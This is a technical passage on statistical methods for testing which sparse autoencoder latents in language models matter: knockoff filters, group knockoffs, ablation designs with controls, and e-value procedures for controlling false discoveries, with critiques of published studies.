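### The importance difference and the threshold

The researcher next fits one model that predicts Y from all the latents and all the knockoffs together. With the lasso, this gives a coefficient bⱼ for each latent and b̃ⱼ for its knockoff, and the importance difference is

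Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

Other importance measures also work, including those from random forests, as long as swapping a latent with its knockoff reverses the sign of its W and changes no other W. *SelectPFN* (2026) points out that the choice among these measures doesn't affect the method's validity but has a very large effect on its power to find real effects.

If latent j adds no information about Y beyond that in the other latents, nothing in the data distinguishes it from its knockoff, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of the W's for all such irrelevant latents behave like independent coin flips, regardless of the magnitudes of the W's. A relevant latent tends to have a large positive W.

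The number of large negative W's is therefore a good guide to how many irrelevant latents have large positive ones. The knockoff+ rule reports every latent with W at or above τ, the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the target FDR. Suppose a researcher tests 60 latents with q = 0.1 and gets these counts:

| Threshold t | Latents with W ≥ t | Latents with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
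|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 3 | 0.160 |

Of these thresholds, 0.3 is the smallest with a ratio of at most 0.1, so the researcher reports 21 latents.

### Why the false discovery rate stays below q

Let R be the number of latents reported. Among the irrelevant latents, let V₊ be the number with W ≥ τ and V₋ the number with W ≤ −τ. The share of false findings is V₊/R, which we can write as a product:

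V₊/R = (1 + V₋)/R × V₊/(1 + V₋)

The factor (1 + V₋)/R is at most q, because the rule keeps this ratio at or below q even when V₋ is replaced by the number of all latents with W ≤ −τ, relevant or not. The other factor, V₊/(1 + V₋), averages less than 1. Suppose the threshold were fixed in advance and m irrelevant latents had |W| above it. Then V₊ would be the number of heads in m coin flips and V₋ the number of tails, and the average of heads/(1 + tails) is exactly 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. A longer argument extends the bound to a threshold that depends on the data. The average share of false findings is therefore at most q.

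The 1 in the numerator is essential. If no latent were relevant, a rule without it would report the latent with the largest |W| whenever that W was positive. This would happen half the time, and every such report would be false. With the 1 and q = 0.1, a report would require a much rarer outcome, such as the ten W's with the largest |W| all being positive, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

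This guarantee holds for any sample size, but only on average over many analyses, so more than 10% of a particular list of 21 latents could be false discoveries.

### Correlated latents get weak controls

Latent A and its knockoff must each have a correlation of 0.95 with B, so their correlation with each other must be at least 0.805. If A and B are to have equally good knockoffs, the corresponding requirements for B raise this minimum to 0.9.

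The equicorrelated construction, which uses the same s for every latent, gives the same answer. It sets s to the smaller of 2λ and 1, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two latents with correlation ρ, λ is 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.95, then s is 0.1 and each latent has a correlation of 0.9 with its knockoff.

The table shows how this affects the comparison if A has an expected z-score of 6, as in the support example, and B has no effect.

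| Correlation between A and B | s | Correlation between A and its knockoff | Expected z-score of A's knockoff | Chance that it exceeds A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5.9 | 27% |

The size of W matters, as well as the 9% chance that its sign is wrong. At a correlation of 0.95, if W is the difference between the two z-scores, A's W averages 0.6 and B's averages 0. Both have a standard deviation of 0.45, so their ranges overlap heavily. If a behavior depended on one latent from each of many such pairs, knockoff+ with q = 0.1 would find only about a third of the relevant latents.

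Larger sets of latents make this worse, because one nearly redundant combination of latents can make s small for all of them. Candès and colleagues warn that the smallest eigenvalue tends to be extremely small when there are many variables, which makes the original variables almost indistinguishable from their knockoffs.

### Knockoffs for whole groups

*The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (Dai and Barber, 2016) requires only that swapping whole groups with their knockoffs leaves the relevant correlations unchanged. If A and B form a group, the researcher never swaps A without B, so A's knockoff still needs a correlation of 0.95 with B's knockoff but no longer with B itself.

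This allows S to have a block of nonzero entries for each group instead of only a diagonal. Dai and Barber set each block to γ times the group's own correlation matrix, with γ as large as possible up to 1. If A and B are the only latents in the analysis, γ is 1 and the correlations between originals and knockoffs, Σ − S, are all zero. For normally distributed activations, the knockoffs are then independent of the originals. A's knockoff has an expected z-score of 0 instead of 5.4, and the pair's importance will almost always exceed that of its knockoffs.

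Correlations between groups can reduce this gain. With two groups, γ stays at 1 as long as no weighted sum of one group's latents has a correlation above 0.5 with a weighted sum of the other's. Group knockoffs therefore help most when correlations are high within groups and low between them.

The rest of the method barely changes. The researcher can sum |b| over a group's latents and subtract the sum for their knockoffs to get one W per group, then apply the same threshold. The FDR is now the expected proportion of selected groups for which the group null hypothesis is true.

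Chu and colleagues developed faster and more flexible ways of choosing the blocks. In simulations with 1,000 variables, four constructions kept the FDR at its 10% target. Dai and Barber's construction took about four seconds but generally had the lowest power. A construction that makes the originals and knockoffs as hard as possible to predict from each other was one of the two most powerful and took about 20 seconds to three minutes. In another simulation, where neighboring variables had a correlation of 0.9, group knockoffs found many more of the true causes than individual knockoffs did.

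Researchers must choose the groups without looking at the outcomes used in the test. Chu and colleagues clustered variants by correlation with a cutoff of 0.5. The same rule would group A with B but leave C on its own. A researcher could still group A with C because they share a decoder direction, since the guarantee doesn't require groups to be based on correlations. To test the sum of A's and C's activations instead, the researcher should replace A and C with the sum. If A and C were kept, the sum would add no information, so its null hypothesis would always be true.

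### Groups of several sizes

Geneticists often want to locate an effect as precisely as the data allow. In *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome*, Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) divided the genome into segments at seven levels. Segments averaged 226,000 DNA letters at the widest level and were single variants at the narrowest. They ran a separate group test at each level, with a target FDR of 10%, on data from about 350,000 people. For platelet count, they reported 1,460 segments at the widest level and 143 single variants at the narrowest.

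In simulations with known causes, this method and SuSiE located distinct effects about equally well. But the guarantee applies to each level separately, so it doesn't cover a list that combines the narrowest findings from all levels. A narrow segment can also be a finding when the wider segment around it is not.

The same approach could work for latents, with clusters at several correlation cutoffs in place of DNA segments. A cutoff fixed in advance may still suit some latents badly. For example, if A and B often fire separately, the data could support a claim about A alone, but a test of {A, B} can't produce one. In *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, Spector and Janson (2022) instead choose the groups after computing probabilities for where the effects are. Their method can start from SuSiE's results, but then it depends on those probabilities,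 and the assumptions about the response behind them, being right. *Refining Genetic Discoveries of Group Knockoffs via A Feature-level Filter* (2024) stays closer to knockoffs. It narrows down the members of a group, and in simulations it did so without losing much power.

### Split Group Knockoffs

A group test can't show whether A and C have the same effect, which matters if a researcher wants to merge them. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) explains that model-X knockoffs can identify two variables that affect an outcome without showing whether their effects are equal.

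*Split Knockoffs*, the method in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021), is designed for such questions. It tests whether a linear combination of coefficients is zero, rather than a single coefficient. For A and C, the combination could be b_A − b_C. *Split Group Knockoffs* (ICML 2026) extends the method to groups of such combinations and proves that the extension controls the FDR for groups.

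The 2026 work applies the method to disagreements between language models and finds them concentrated in subjects with more complex meaning and reasoning. A similar test on latents could find pairs that a researcher should not merge because their coefficients differ. A pair that the test didn't flag might still have different effects that the data were too weak to reveal. The method also doesn't supply the groups or a distribution for the latents' activations, and equal regression coefficients wouldn't show that ablating each latent has the same effect.

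### Six groups would yield nothing

Knockoff+ has a minimum report size. Even if no W is below −t, the ratio is 1/R, so a researcher can't report anything unless R is at least 1/q, which is 10 findings for q = 0.1 and 20 for q = 0.05. If a behavior depends on six groups of latents and all six have huge positive W's, the ratio is 1/6, or about 0.17, and a researcher using q = 0.1 can't report any of them, no matter how much data they collect.

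In genetics, too, Sesia and colleagues reported no findings for glaucoma, although a standard analysis of the same data had found five locations. Their method did much better on height and platelet counts, which depend on a great many variants. A language model's behaviors could resemble either case.

Generating several knockoffs per latent reduces the minimum. With m knockoffs, an irrelevant group ranks above all of its knockoffs in one of every m + 1 comparisons on average, so there are about m cases where a knockoff ranks highest for each false finding. The numerator can therefore be divided by m, which lowers the minimum to 1/(mq), or 2 for m = 5 and q = 0.1. The six groups would then qualify if no more than two knockoffs ranked above their originals at that threshold. In a genetic simulation with few causes, *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure* (2018) found almost no power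 with single knockoffs and better results with several.

The extra knockoffs must also be exchangeable with one another. If A and B are tested individually, using five knockoffs for each would reduce s from 0.1 to 0.06. If A and B instead form the only group, their knockoffs can still be independent of the originals, so using several knockoffs works well with group testing.

Dropping the 1 from the numerator is a weaker remedy. Candès and colleagues prove that this version controls a modified FDR, which adds 1/q to the number of findings in the denominator. With six findings and q = 0.1, the modified rate would allow an average of 1.6 false findings, or 27% of the six.

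Splitting can make the minimum easier to reach because the pieces of one concept count as separate findings. Suppose a researcher reports 20 latents, of which ten are pieces of one concept and two others are false, so 10% of the findings are false. If the researcher then merges the ten pieces, 11 findings remain and 18% of them are false. It is therefore better to merge split latents before the test than after it.

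### 129 sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The SAE has 32,768 latents and reads the activations after layer 3. The outcome was the label, positive or negative, that people had given each of 4,096 sentences from movie reviews.

Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, estimated their covariances, and generated one equicorrelated Gaussian knockoff for each. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicted the label from all 1,024 variables. At q = 0.1, 129 latents passed the threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 had a W below −0.158. The top latent, 8905, fires on 74% of inputs, and the third, 26371, on 5%.

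Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry task-relevant information and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because FDR control limits errors only among the latents that pass. A relevant latent can fail because its effect is weak or because it is highly correlated with another latent. Enkhbayar tested latents individually, not in groups, so two exact copies of a sentiment latent would both count as noise. The paper suggests group tests for future work.

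The signs of the W's suggest a different figure. Of the W's, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If the knockoffs were valid, irrelevant latents would have about as many negative W's as positive ones, so at least about 152 of the latents with positive W's, or 30% of all the latents tested, would have to be relevant. The true share could be much higher, because relevant latents can also have small or negative W's. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative W's as signs of misleading latents, but irrelevant latents will produce negative values by chance.

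Choosing latents by activity doesn't invalidate the test, because the selection ignores the labels. But the test then measures what each latent adds to predicting the label beyond the other 511 chosen latents, rather than beyond the whole dictionary. A latent may pass because it correlates with a more relevant one among the 32,256 left out. Selecting by activity also favors latents that fire often or strongly, so it could exclude a latent that responds to one rare but decisive word.

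The W's of the selected latents in the study are on average 5.4 times as large as the typical absolute W of the rest. This is weak evidence because Enkhbayar selected latents for having a large W. The ratio would be about 2 even for the top quarter of values drawn from pure normal noise.

The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to train it. An ordinary linear classifier with 1,024 variables of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 training labels right through overfitting, although an L1 penalty would lower this. The paper says in one place that the classifier used all 1,024 variables and in another that it used only the selected latents, which would make overfitting less severe. Accuracy on new sentences would have shown how much of the 77.4% was due to overfitting.

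The word "real" in the title also overstates what the test can show. People assigned the sentiment labels, so a latent can pass without affecting Pythia-70M's output. It may not even reflect anything the SAE learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that some of the tens of thousands of latents in a dictionary will match a concept by chance, which can inflate the scores of classifiers built on the best latents.

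### Are Gaussian knockoffs good enough?

The study's FDR guarantee assumes that activations are Gaussian, which they aren't. For example, a latent might fire on 5% of messages, always with an activation of 1. A Gaussian knockoff with the same mean and variance would be negative on about 41% of messages and almost never exactly zero, so it would be easy to distinguish from the original.

This doesn't always matter. Chu and colleagues generated Gaussian knockoffs for real genetic variants, whose values are 0, 1 or 2. A variant with a frequency of 1% is zero in 98% of people, so it is about as sparse as many latents. The knockoffs controlled the FDR in their main simulations, which had 2,000 people and 8,844 variants. Chu and colleagues expect second-order knockoffs to work well when the importance measure depends only on averages and correlations. But their simulated outcomes were linear in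 the variants.

The earlier example of a response that levels off shows what can go wrong otherwise. When A's activation is 0, 1 or 4, the output and the activation of the irrelevant latent B are both 0, 1 or 1, respectively. A's activation determines B's, so B's individual null hypothesis is true. The exchange property would require B's knockoff to have the same relationship to A, which would make it an exact copy of B and give B a W of zero.

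A Gaussian knockoff only has to match the correlation between A and B, which is 0.69. With the equicorrelated construction, B's knockoff has a correlation of 0.39 with B. B's correlation with the output is 1 and its knockoff's is only 0.39, so with enough data B would always falsely look relevant.

Gaussian knockoffs can also fail by selecting too few latents, and Khera (2026) recovered none with them. A researcher can't tell from the number of latents selected whether the knockoffs were valid.

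### What would serve as a distribution for latents

Geneticists have good reason to trust their model of X. They use hidden Markov models, which describe each person's DNA as a sequence of segments of a few common types and capture the correlations between neighboring variants well. Sesia and colleagues assume only that such a model describes X, and they can fit it to hundreds of thousands of people. But the model they used was less accurate for rare variants and did not describe differences between populations.

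Nothing similar is known about latents. Their joint distribution depends on the text, the language model and the SAE's encoder. But researchers can record activations on millions of texts without measuring any behavior, and Candès and colleagues list a large supply of such data among the situations in which their approach makes sense. Some neural networks, such as the "deep knockoffs" mentioned in *SelectPFN*, learn to generate knockoffs for non-Gaussian variables. They could be trained on these activations, though good training results wouldn't prove that the exchange property holds.

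Researchers can at least look for violations by swapping some latents with their knockoffs in half of a set of new texts and training a classifier to tell the two halves apart. An accuracy clearly above 50% would show that the knockoffs are invalid. For the Gaussian knockoffs described above, negative values alone would be enough to distinguish the halves.

In a TopK SAE, exactly k latents fire on every token. This must remain true after a researcher swaps a latent with its knockoff, so the knockoff must fire on the same tokens as the original and can differ only in how strongly it fires. A valid test on tokens therefore has no power to detect a behavior that depends only on whether a latent fires. Averaging activations over each message loosens this constraint. Testing groups of latents also loosens it, because a group's knockoffs only need to match the number of latents in the group that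 fire on each token.

For a short list of candidates, the conditional randomization test of Candès and colleagues may be more practical. For one latent at a time, it draws many random copies from that latent's distribution given the other latents, then compares the real latent with the copies. The researcher therefore needs only a model that predicts each latent from the others. For latents recorded as on or off, this could be a logistic regression trained on unlabeled text, with its predicted probabilities checked on new text.

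In the support example's 1,000 messages, A is on with probability 192/200 = 0.96 when B is on and 8/800 = 0.01 when B is off. Suppose the model apologizes exactly when A is on, so it apologizes 200 times. The test statistic for a latent is the number of apologies among the messages where that latent is on.

| Latent | Apologies when the real latent is on | Average for its random copies |
|---|---|---|
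| A | 200 | 184 |
| B | 192 | 192 |

The copies of A have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the real A is far outside their range. The real B is exactly average. The test correctly shows that A adds information and B doesn't, even though the two latents differ on only 16 messages. With a noisier outcome, 16 messages might not be enough. The researcher could then draw new values for A and B together to test them as a group.

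If K copies are drawn and n of them do at least as well as the real latent, the p-value is (1 + n)/(K + 1). This test has no minimum report size, so six groups could all be reported. The drawback is computing time. To keep the chance of any false finding among 50 candidates at 5%, a researcher could require a p-value of 0.001 or less for each, which takes at least 999 copies per candidate and about 50,000 calculations of the statistic in total. This is fast if the statistic is a count, but slow if each calculation requires a large regression.

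As Guo and colleagues point out about Enkhbayar's study, controlling errors in selection leaves the effect of an intervention untested.

Candès and colleagues also recommend their approach when researchers control the variables themselves, as in experiments that switch off genes. Researchers can do this with latents by flipping one coin for A and another for B on each message, then ablating each latent whose coin comes up heads. If X records the coin flips instead of the activations, its distribution is known exactly. The flips for A and B are independent even though the latents' activations have a correlation of 0.95, and a second set of flips would be a perfect set of knockoffs.

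This design would also help with the support model that apologizes in response to either direction. Ablating A alone stops only 8 of its 208 apologies. If we also ablate B half the time, ablating A makes a difference on those 8 messages and on about half of the 192 where both latents are on, or about 104 of 208 (50%).

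## Ablate latents singly and together

Random ablation can separate the effects of latents A and B because the researcher chooses when each one is off, independently of the text. Human geneticists can rarely do this. They can edit a variant in cells or animals, but they can't switch it off in a patient and see whether the disease goes away. Anyone with a language model's weights can run the same customer message with and without latent A, keeping everything else the same. This comparison doesn't require a model of how activations are distributed, but its result depends on what the researcher removes and what they compare it with.

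### The procedure

1. Choose the score, the candidate latents and the groups in advance, then test them on messages that played no part in the choice.
2. Run the model on each message and record the activation vector x and the SAE's error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change latent j's activation from zⱼ to a reference value rⱼ, decode, and add e back. The edited vector is x − (zⱼ − rⱼ)dⱼ.
4. Run the later layers and record the change in the score.
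5. Do this for each latent alone, for the whole group at once, and for control latents.

Adding the error e back matters because it can be large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, put public SAEs after all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. On their prompts, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Leaving out e at layer 22 would therefore remove about half the variance along with the latent. Another way to isolate the latent is to compare reconstructions with and without it, leaving e out of both, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do in part of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. But the model then runs on degraded activations in both cases.

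Zero ablation sets rⱼ to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the latent's average over some reference set. Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value for many of a model's units. Zero is an ordinary value for most latents, however, because they are off on most tokens.

Mean ablation can hide the effect of a latent that fires rarely. If A has an activation of 1 on 200 of 1,000 messages and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.2, so mean ablation subtracts 0.8 on those 200 messages and adds 0.2 on the other 800. If the score responds linearly, the average effect over all the messages is zero, however much the model relies on A. A better baseline is A's mean over similar messages without a complaint. A is usually off on those messages, so the result is close to zero ablation. The choice between mean and zero ablation matters more for latents that fire on nearly all messages.

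The researcher also has to choose which tokens to ablate at. Hoang and colleagues ablate only at the last token of the prompt, while Guo and colleagues ablate at every token but the first. Ablating at every token but the first is safer for claims about whole messages, because later layers can still read a direction from any token where it remains.

### When single ablations understate a group

Suppose the apology score is the log-probability of an apology, and the researcher measures it on messages where A and B are both on. In this invented example, removing A alone lowers the score by 0.2, removing B alone lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1.4. If D(S) is the average drop from removing the set S, the interaction term is

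I(A, B) = D({A, B}) − D({A}) − D({B}) = 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1

The single effects add up to 0.3, about a fifth of what the pair does.

The usual explanation for a large positive interaction is backup in the later layers. These layers may respond to the sum of the two directions and level off, so that either direction alone is nearly enough. Or a later component may do nothing while A's direction is present and take over when it is removed. The interaction term can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to check whether some later component becomes more active after the ablation.

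If a third latent outside the group can compensate for the loss of A and B, removing both may have little effect, so a small group effect doesn't prove that the group is irrelevant.

The same numbers look different if the researcher starts with both latents removed and restores them.

| Latents present | Apology score compared with neither |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| A only | 1.3 |
| B only | 1.2 |
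| both | 1.4 |

Restoring A alone adds 1.3 and restoring B alone adds 1.2. These effects sum to more than the pair's joint effect, whereas the effects of removing each latent alone sum to less. If a report needs one number per latent, it can average each latent's effect over the two orders of removal. This average, called the Shapley value, is (0.2 + 1.3)/2 = 0.75 for A and (0.1 + 1.2)/2 = 0.65 for B, which add up to the joint effect of 1.4. The averages hide that each latent can compensate for the other's removal, so the report should also give the single and joint effects.

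A group of n latents has 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten latents. A smaller design ablates each latent alone, the whole group, and all but one latent, with each latent spared in turn. That takes 21 ablations for ten latents, and ablating all but one shows whether the remaining latent can produce the behavior without the others.

### When they overstate it

If the model apologizes only when both directions are present, removing either one stops the apology, so adding the two individual effects counts the same loss twice.

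| How the later layers use A and B | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either is nearly enough | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| the contributions add up | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| both are necessary | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |

A model of gene activity in single cells showed this kind of overlap. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports joint ablations of 20 pairs of SAE latents, with both latents in each pair drawn from the same biological pathway. For every pair, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. Ablations of eight triplets, on 200 cells each, showed still more overlap.

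The study calls this redundancy, but two latents that back each other up are also redundant, and their interaction has the opposite sign. Reporting the interaction itself is clearer. The study also measured the change in many later latents, not one signed score. If researchers measure the overall size of such a change, two equal effects at right angles have a joint size √2 times the size of either one, or 0.71 of their sum, without any interaction. A ratio of 0.74 would then be weak evidence of overlap.

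Reports should state the scale even for a single score, because the interaction depends on it. Suppose an apology has a probability of 0.8, removing either latent alone halves it, and removing both leaves 0.2. The interaction is zero in log-probability but 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2 in probability.

### A and B, but not A and C

Ablation is a good way to distinguish A from B. Only 16 messages of ordinary text could be used for this, but ablation can use all 192 messages where both latents are active, because removing A leaves B's direction in place. Removing B has no effect if the model uses only A's direction. If the model uses both directions, ablating A and B together shows this.

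A and C share a direction. Ablating A subtracts a multiple of that direction on ordinary complaints, and ablating C does the same on complaints with an order number. If both ablations reduce apologies, the direction matters on both kinds of message. This result is equally consistent with one feature that the SAE split in two and with two features that happen to share a direction.

The researcher can test whether an order number changes how the model responds to the direction by making an edit of the same size in messages with and without one. This tests the direction and its context, but it can't distinguish A from C. Whether A and C exist as separate latents may depend on the SAE, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of ablating a latent with the effect of ablating its match in a second SAE.

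The problem probably affects the latents that researchers care about most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measured how similar the encoder directions were in pairs of latents that shared a direction. The average similarity was 0.43 among dominant latents and 0.66 among the rest. Two latents with less similar encoders are more likely to fire on different inputs.

A latent's direction can also matter even when ablating the latent has no effect. In a toy model with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* matched 22 features to latents by direction. Two of the matched latents in a well-trained SAE, and 17 in a degraded one, never fired when their feature was present. Some failed because two features pointed in exactly opposite directions. A latent can then match both features if the researcher ignores the sign, but it fires for only one. Ablating it when the other feature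 is present does nothing, but pushing along its direction with the correct sign changes that feature strongly and selectively.

### Nine latents and their matched controls

Removing any active latent may disturb the model slightly, so an ablation effect is weak evidence without controls. Hoang and colleagues tested groups of latents in Gemma-2-2B on four tasks in which the prompt supplies the pattern. The tasks were copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, learning from the prompt which words go with which label, using rules about invented categories, and translating from a few examples.

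For each task, they selected the latents active on at least 90% of examples and applied a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. They then removed the whole set at the last token, keeping the error term. Each of the 20 control sets had the same number of latents as the selected set, with similar firing rates and activation strengths. The table gives accuracy after ablation, measured on examples the model originally got right, with the control average in brackets.

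| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labels | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Invented categories | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

The selected set did more damage than its controls in all 12 cases, but the difference varied greatly. In the TopK SAE, removing nine selected latents nearly destroyed performance on the label task, while removing similar sets of nine lowered it by about six points. In the ReLU SAE, removing the copying latents did only 2.6 points more damage than removing their controls.

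These are joint effects, so, as Hoang and colleagues say, they don't imply that each latent is necessary. One of the nine could account for most of the effect. The control latents are also imperfectly matched to the nine. The researchers selected every latent that met their criteria, so each control must have failed at least one criterion and was probably active a little less reliably.

When choosing a control pair for latents like A and B, the researcher should also match how often the two fire together. Removing A and B usually subtracts two vectors from the same message. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 20% of messages would fire together on only 4%, so removing them would usually be a smaller edit.

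An average can also hide variation in a latent's effect across contexts. Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few latents had effects in the same direction every time. If removing A makes apologies more likely on some messages and less likely on others, the average may be near zero, so the researcher should report the spread as well.

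### Is the effect specific?

A latent can affect the output without doing what its label suggests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested for this in SAEs for two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers labeled each latent with the next token most overrepresented when it fired, and kept the 150 strongest cases at each of four model layers. They then removed each latent on new text and measured whether prediction loss rose more where the latent's label token came next than elsewhere. A latent passed if the difference was more than 1.96 standard errors and loss on the label token rose.

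Of the 600 latents, 405 had enough data and a matched control. The test supported 45% of these, compared with 0.5% of the controls, which had similar activity but different labels. So the labels carry information about effects, but more than half of the strongest cases failed the test.

The control figure is below the roughly 2.5% pass rate expected by chance for a latent with no effect anywhere, probably because the controls affected their own tokens, which counted against them here. The controls therefore show that the effect is specific to a label, but they don't measure the test's false positive rate.

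The test may also have missed real effects. The researchers checked this with positive controls, which are directions computed from the model's gradients that should affect the chosen token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these controls, and 40% of the labeled latents passed. In Pythia-410M, removing the control directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a latent's failure there is hard to interpret. Activating latents where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the 405 latents, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. For the support model, a good positive control would be a direction already known to change apologies.

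### 256 shared latents that the task didn't need

Li and Subramani asked whether the same latents matter from one example to the next. For each of six tasks, they scored latents on 1,000 examples with a gradient-based method and took the top 10% of scored latents on each example. They then grouped the latents that were in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. These groups averaged 226 latents, out of 425,984 in the 26 SAEs.

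On average, only 17.3% of an example's top latents belonged to its task's group. The groups still mattered on four of the six tasks. With a task's own group removed, the model lost all of its accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's group typically lowered accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31%. Averaged over all six tasks, removing a task's own group lowered accuracy more than removing another task's, by 28.3% of the original accuracy. Another behavior's group is therefore a useful control for the support model, because removing it shows how much damage comes from losing latents that many tasks need.

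Indirect object identification gave a different result. In this task, the model reads text like "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Ann". Removing the 256 latents in the task's group left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of latents for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick the name vary between examples.

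The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. Each example had about 10,700 to 31,100 scored latents, depending on the task, so the top 10% contains at least 1,000, several times as many as the shared group. The researchers had also chosen the top 10% for their estimated effect on the same example. Ablating random sets of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the number of latents removed. Either way, a group built only from recurring latents can miss ones that the behavior depends on.

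### E-values and the e-BH rule

Enkhbayar notes that ablation alone doesn't solve the problem of testing many candidates. Some latents will seem to matter by chance, and adding messages until a result looks convincing makes this worse. E-values deal with both problems.

*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null. The chance that it reaches 20 under the null is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1.

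Paired ablations can supply one. Let Dₜ be the drop in the probability of an apology when the researcher removes latent A from message t, so that Dₜ is between −1 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the average drop is zero or negative. Starting from 1, the researcher multiplies by

1 + λDₜ

after each message, with λ between 0 and 1 and chosen before seeing Dₜ. If the null is true and the messages are independent, each factor averages at most 1, and so does the product, even if the researcher stops whenever they like. With λ = 0.5 and a steady drop of 0.2, the product grows by 10% per message.

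Given e-values for K candidates and a target false discovery rate α, the e-BH rule finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have e-values of K/(αk) or more, and reports those k candidates. With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, a single finding needs an e-value of 1,780, but six findings need only about 297 each. In the steady example, reaching these thresholds takes 79 and 60 messages, respectively. Unlike the knockoff+ rule, e-BH has no minimum report size.

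E-values for A and B will be strongly dependent, since they come from the same messages and nearly the same activations. e-BH still controls the false discovery rate, because its proof only adds up averages, which works however the e-values depend on one another. If the list has R latents, each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so its share of the list, 1/R, is at most αE/K. E averages at most 1 for a latent with no effect, so each such latent adds at most α/K to the expected share of false findings. There are at most K of them, so the total is at most α.

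Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tested SAE latents in GPT-2 small by computing e-values from paired ablations and applying e-BH to them. On indirect object identification, the procedure selected six of 89 candidate latents at a target false discovery rate of 5%, while Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. In a synthetic test with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found latents at rates proportional to the size of their effects.

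This is the most direct evidence so far that error control and ablation can work together, but it doesn't show that knockoffs failed because of the Gaussian assumption. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about an outcome, not whether the model needs that latent. Also, the standard knockoff+ rule at 5% reports either at least 20 findings or none. If Khera used that rule at that level, six true latents would have produced an empty list even with perfect knockoffs.

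E-values can also save computing time because they allow early stopping. Lin and colleagues choose each new test partly at random but favor candidates whose evidence is growing fastest. They stop testing a candidate once it is on the list, and no later result can then remove it. For researchers who want to know the size of an effect, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) constructs confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check them. In experiments that included GPT-2 small on the same task, intervals that adapt to the variance reduced the computation needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

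### An e-value for a group

Testing latents one at a time can still miss a redundant group. Consider the model that apologizes in response to either A's or B's direction, with 89 candidates and λ = 0.5. Removing A stops an apology on only the 8 of 1,000 messages where A is on without B. Each of these multiplies the e-value by 1.5, for a final value of 1.5⁸, or about 26. Even λ = 1 would give only 256, far short of 1,780. The result for B is the same, so e-BH would report neither A nor B unless at least 68 other candidates had e-values of about 26 or more.

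The solution is to define Dₜ as the drop from removing both latents on message t. Removing the pair stops 208 apologies, so its e-value passes the threshold after about 90 messages. Removing A alone would take about 2,400 messages, and if A and B always fired together, its e-value would never pass. Averaging the e-values from the two single ablations would be a valid test of whether either latent has an effect, but it would miss the same effect, because each ablation leaves the other latent active as a backup.

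To show that the group does more than a matched control group, the researcher can remove each in turn and multiply by

1 + λ(Dₜ − Cₜ)/2

where Cₜ is the drop from removing the controls. Dividing by 2 keeps the factor from becoming negative, since the difference can be as low as −2. The researcher should choose the control group before looking at the test messages, or draw a new one at random for each message.

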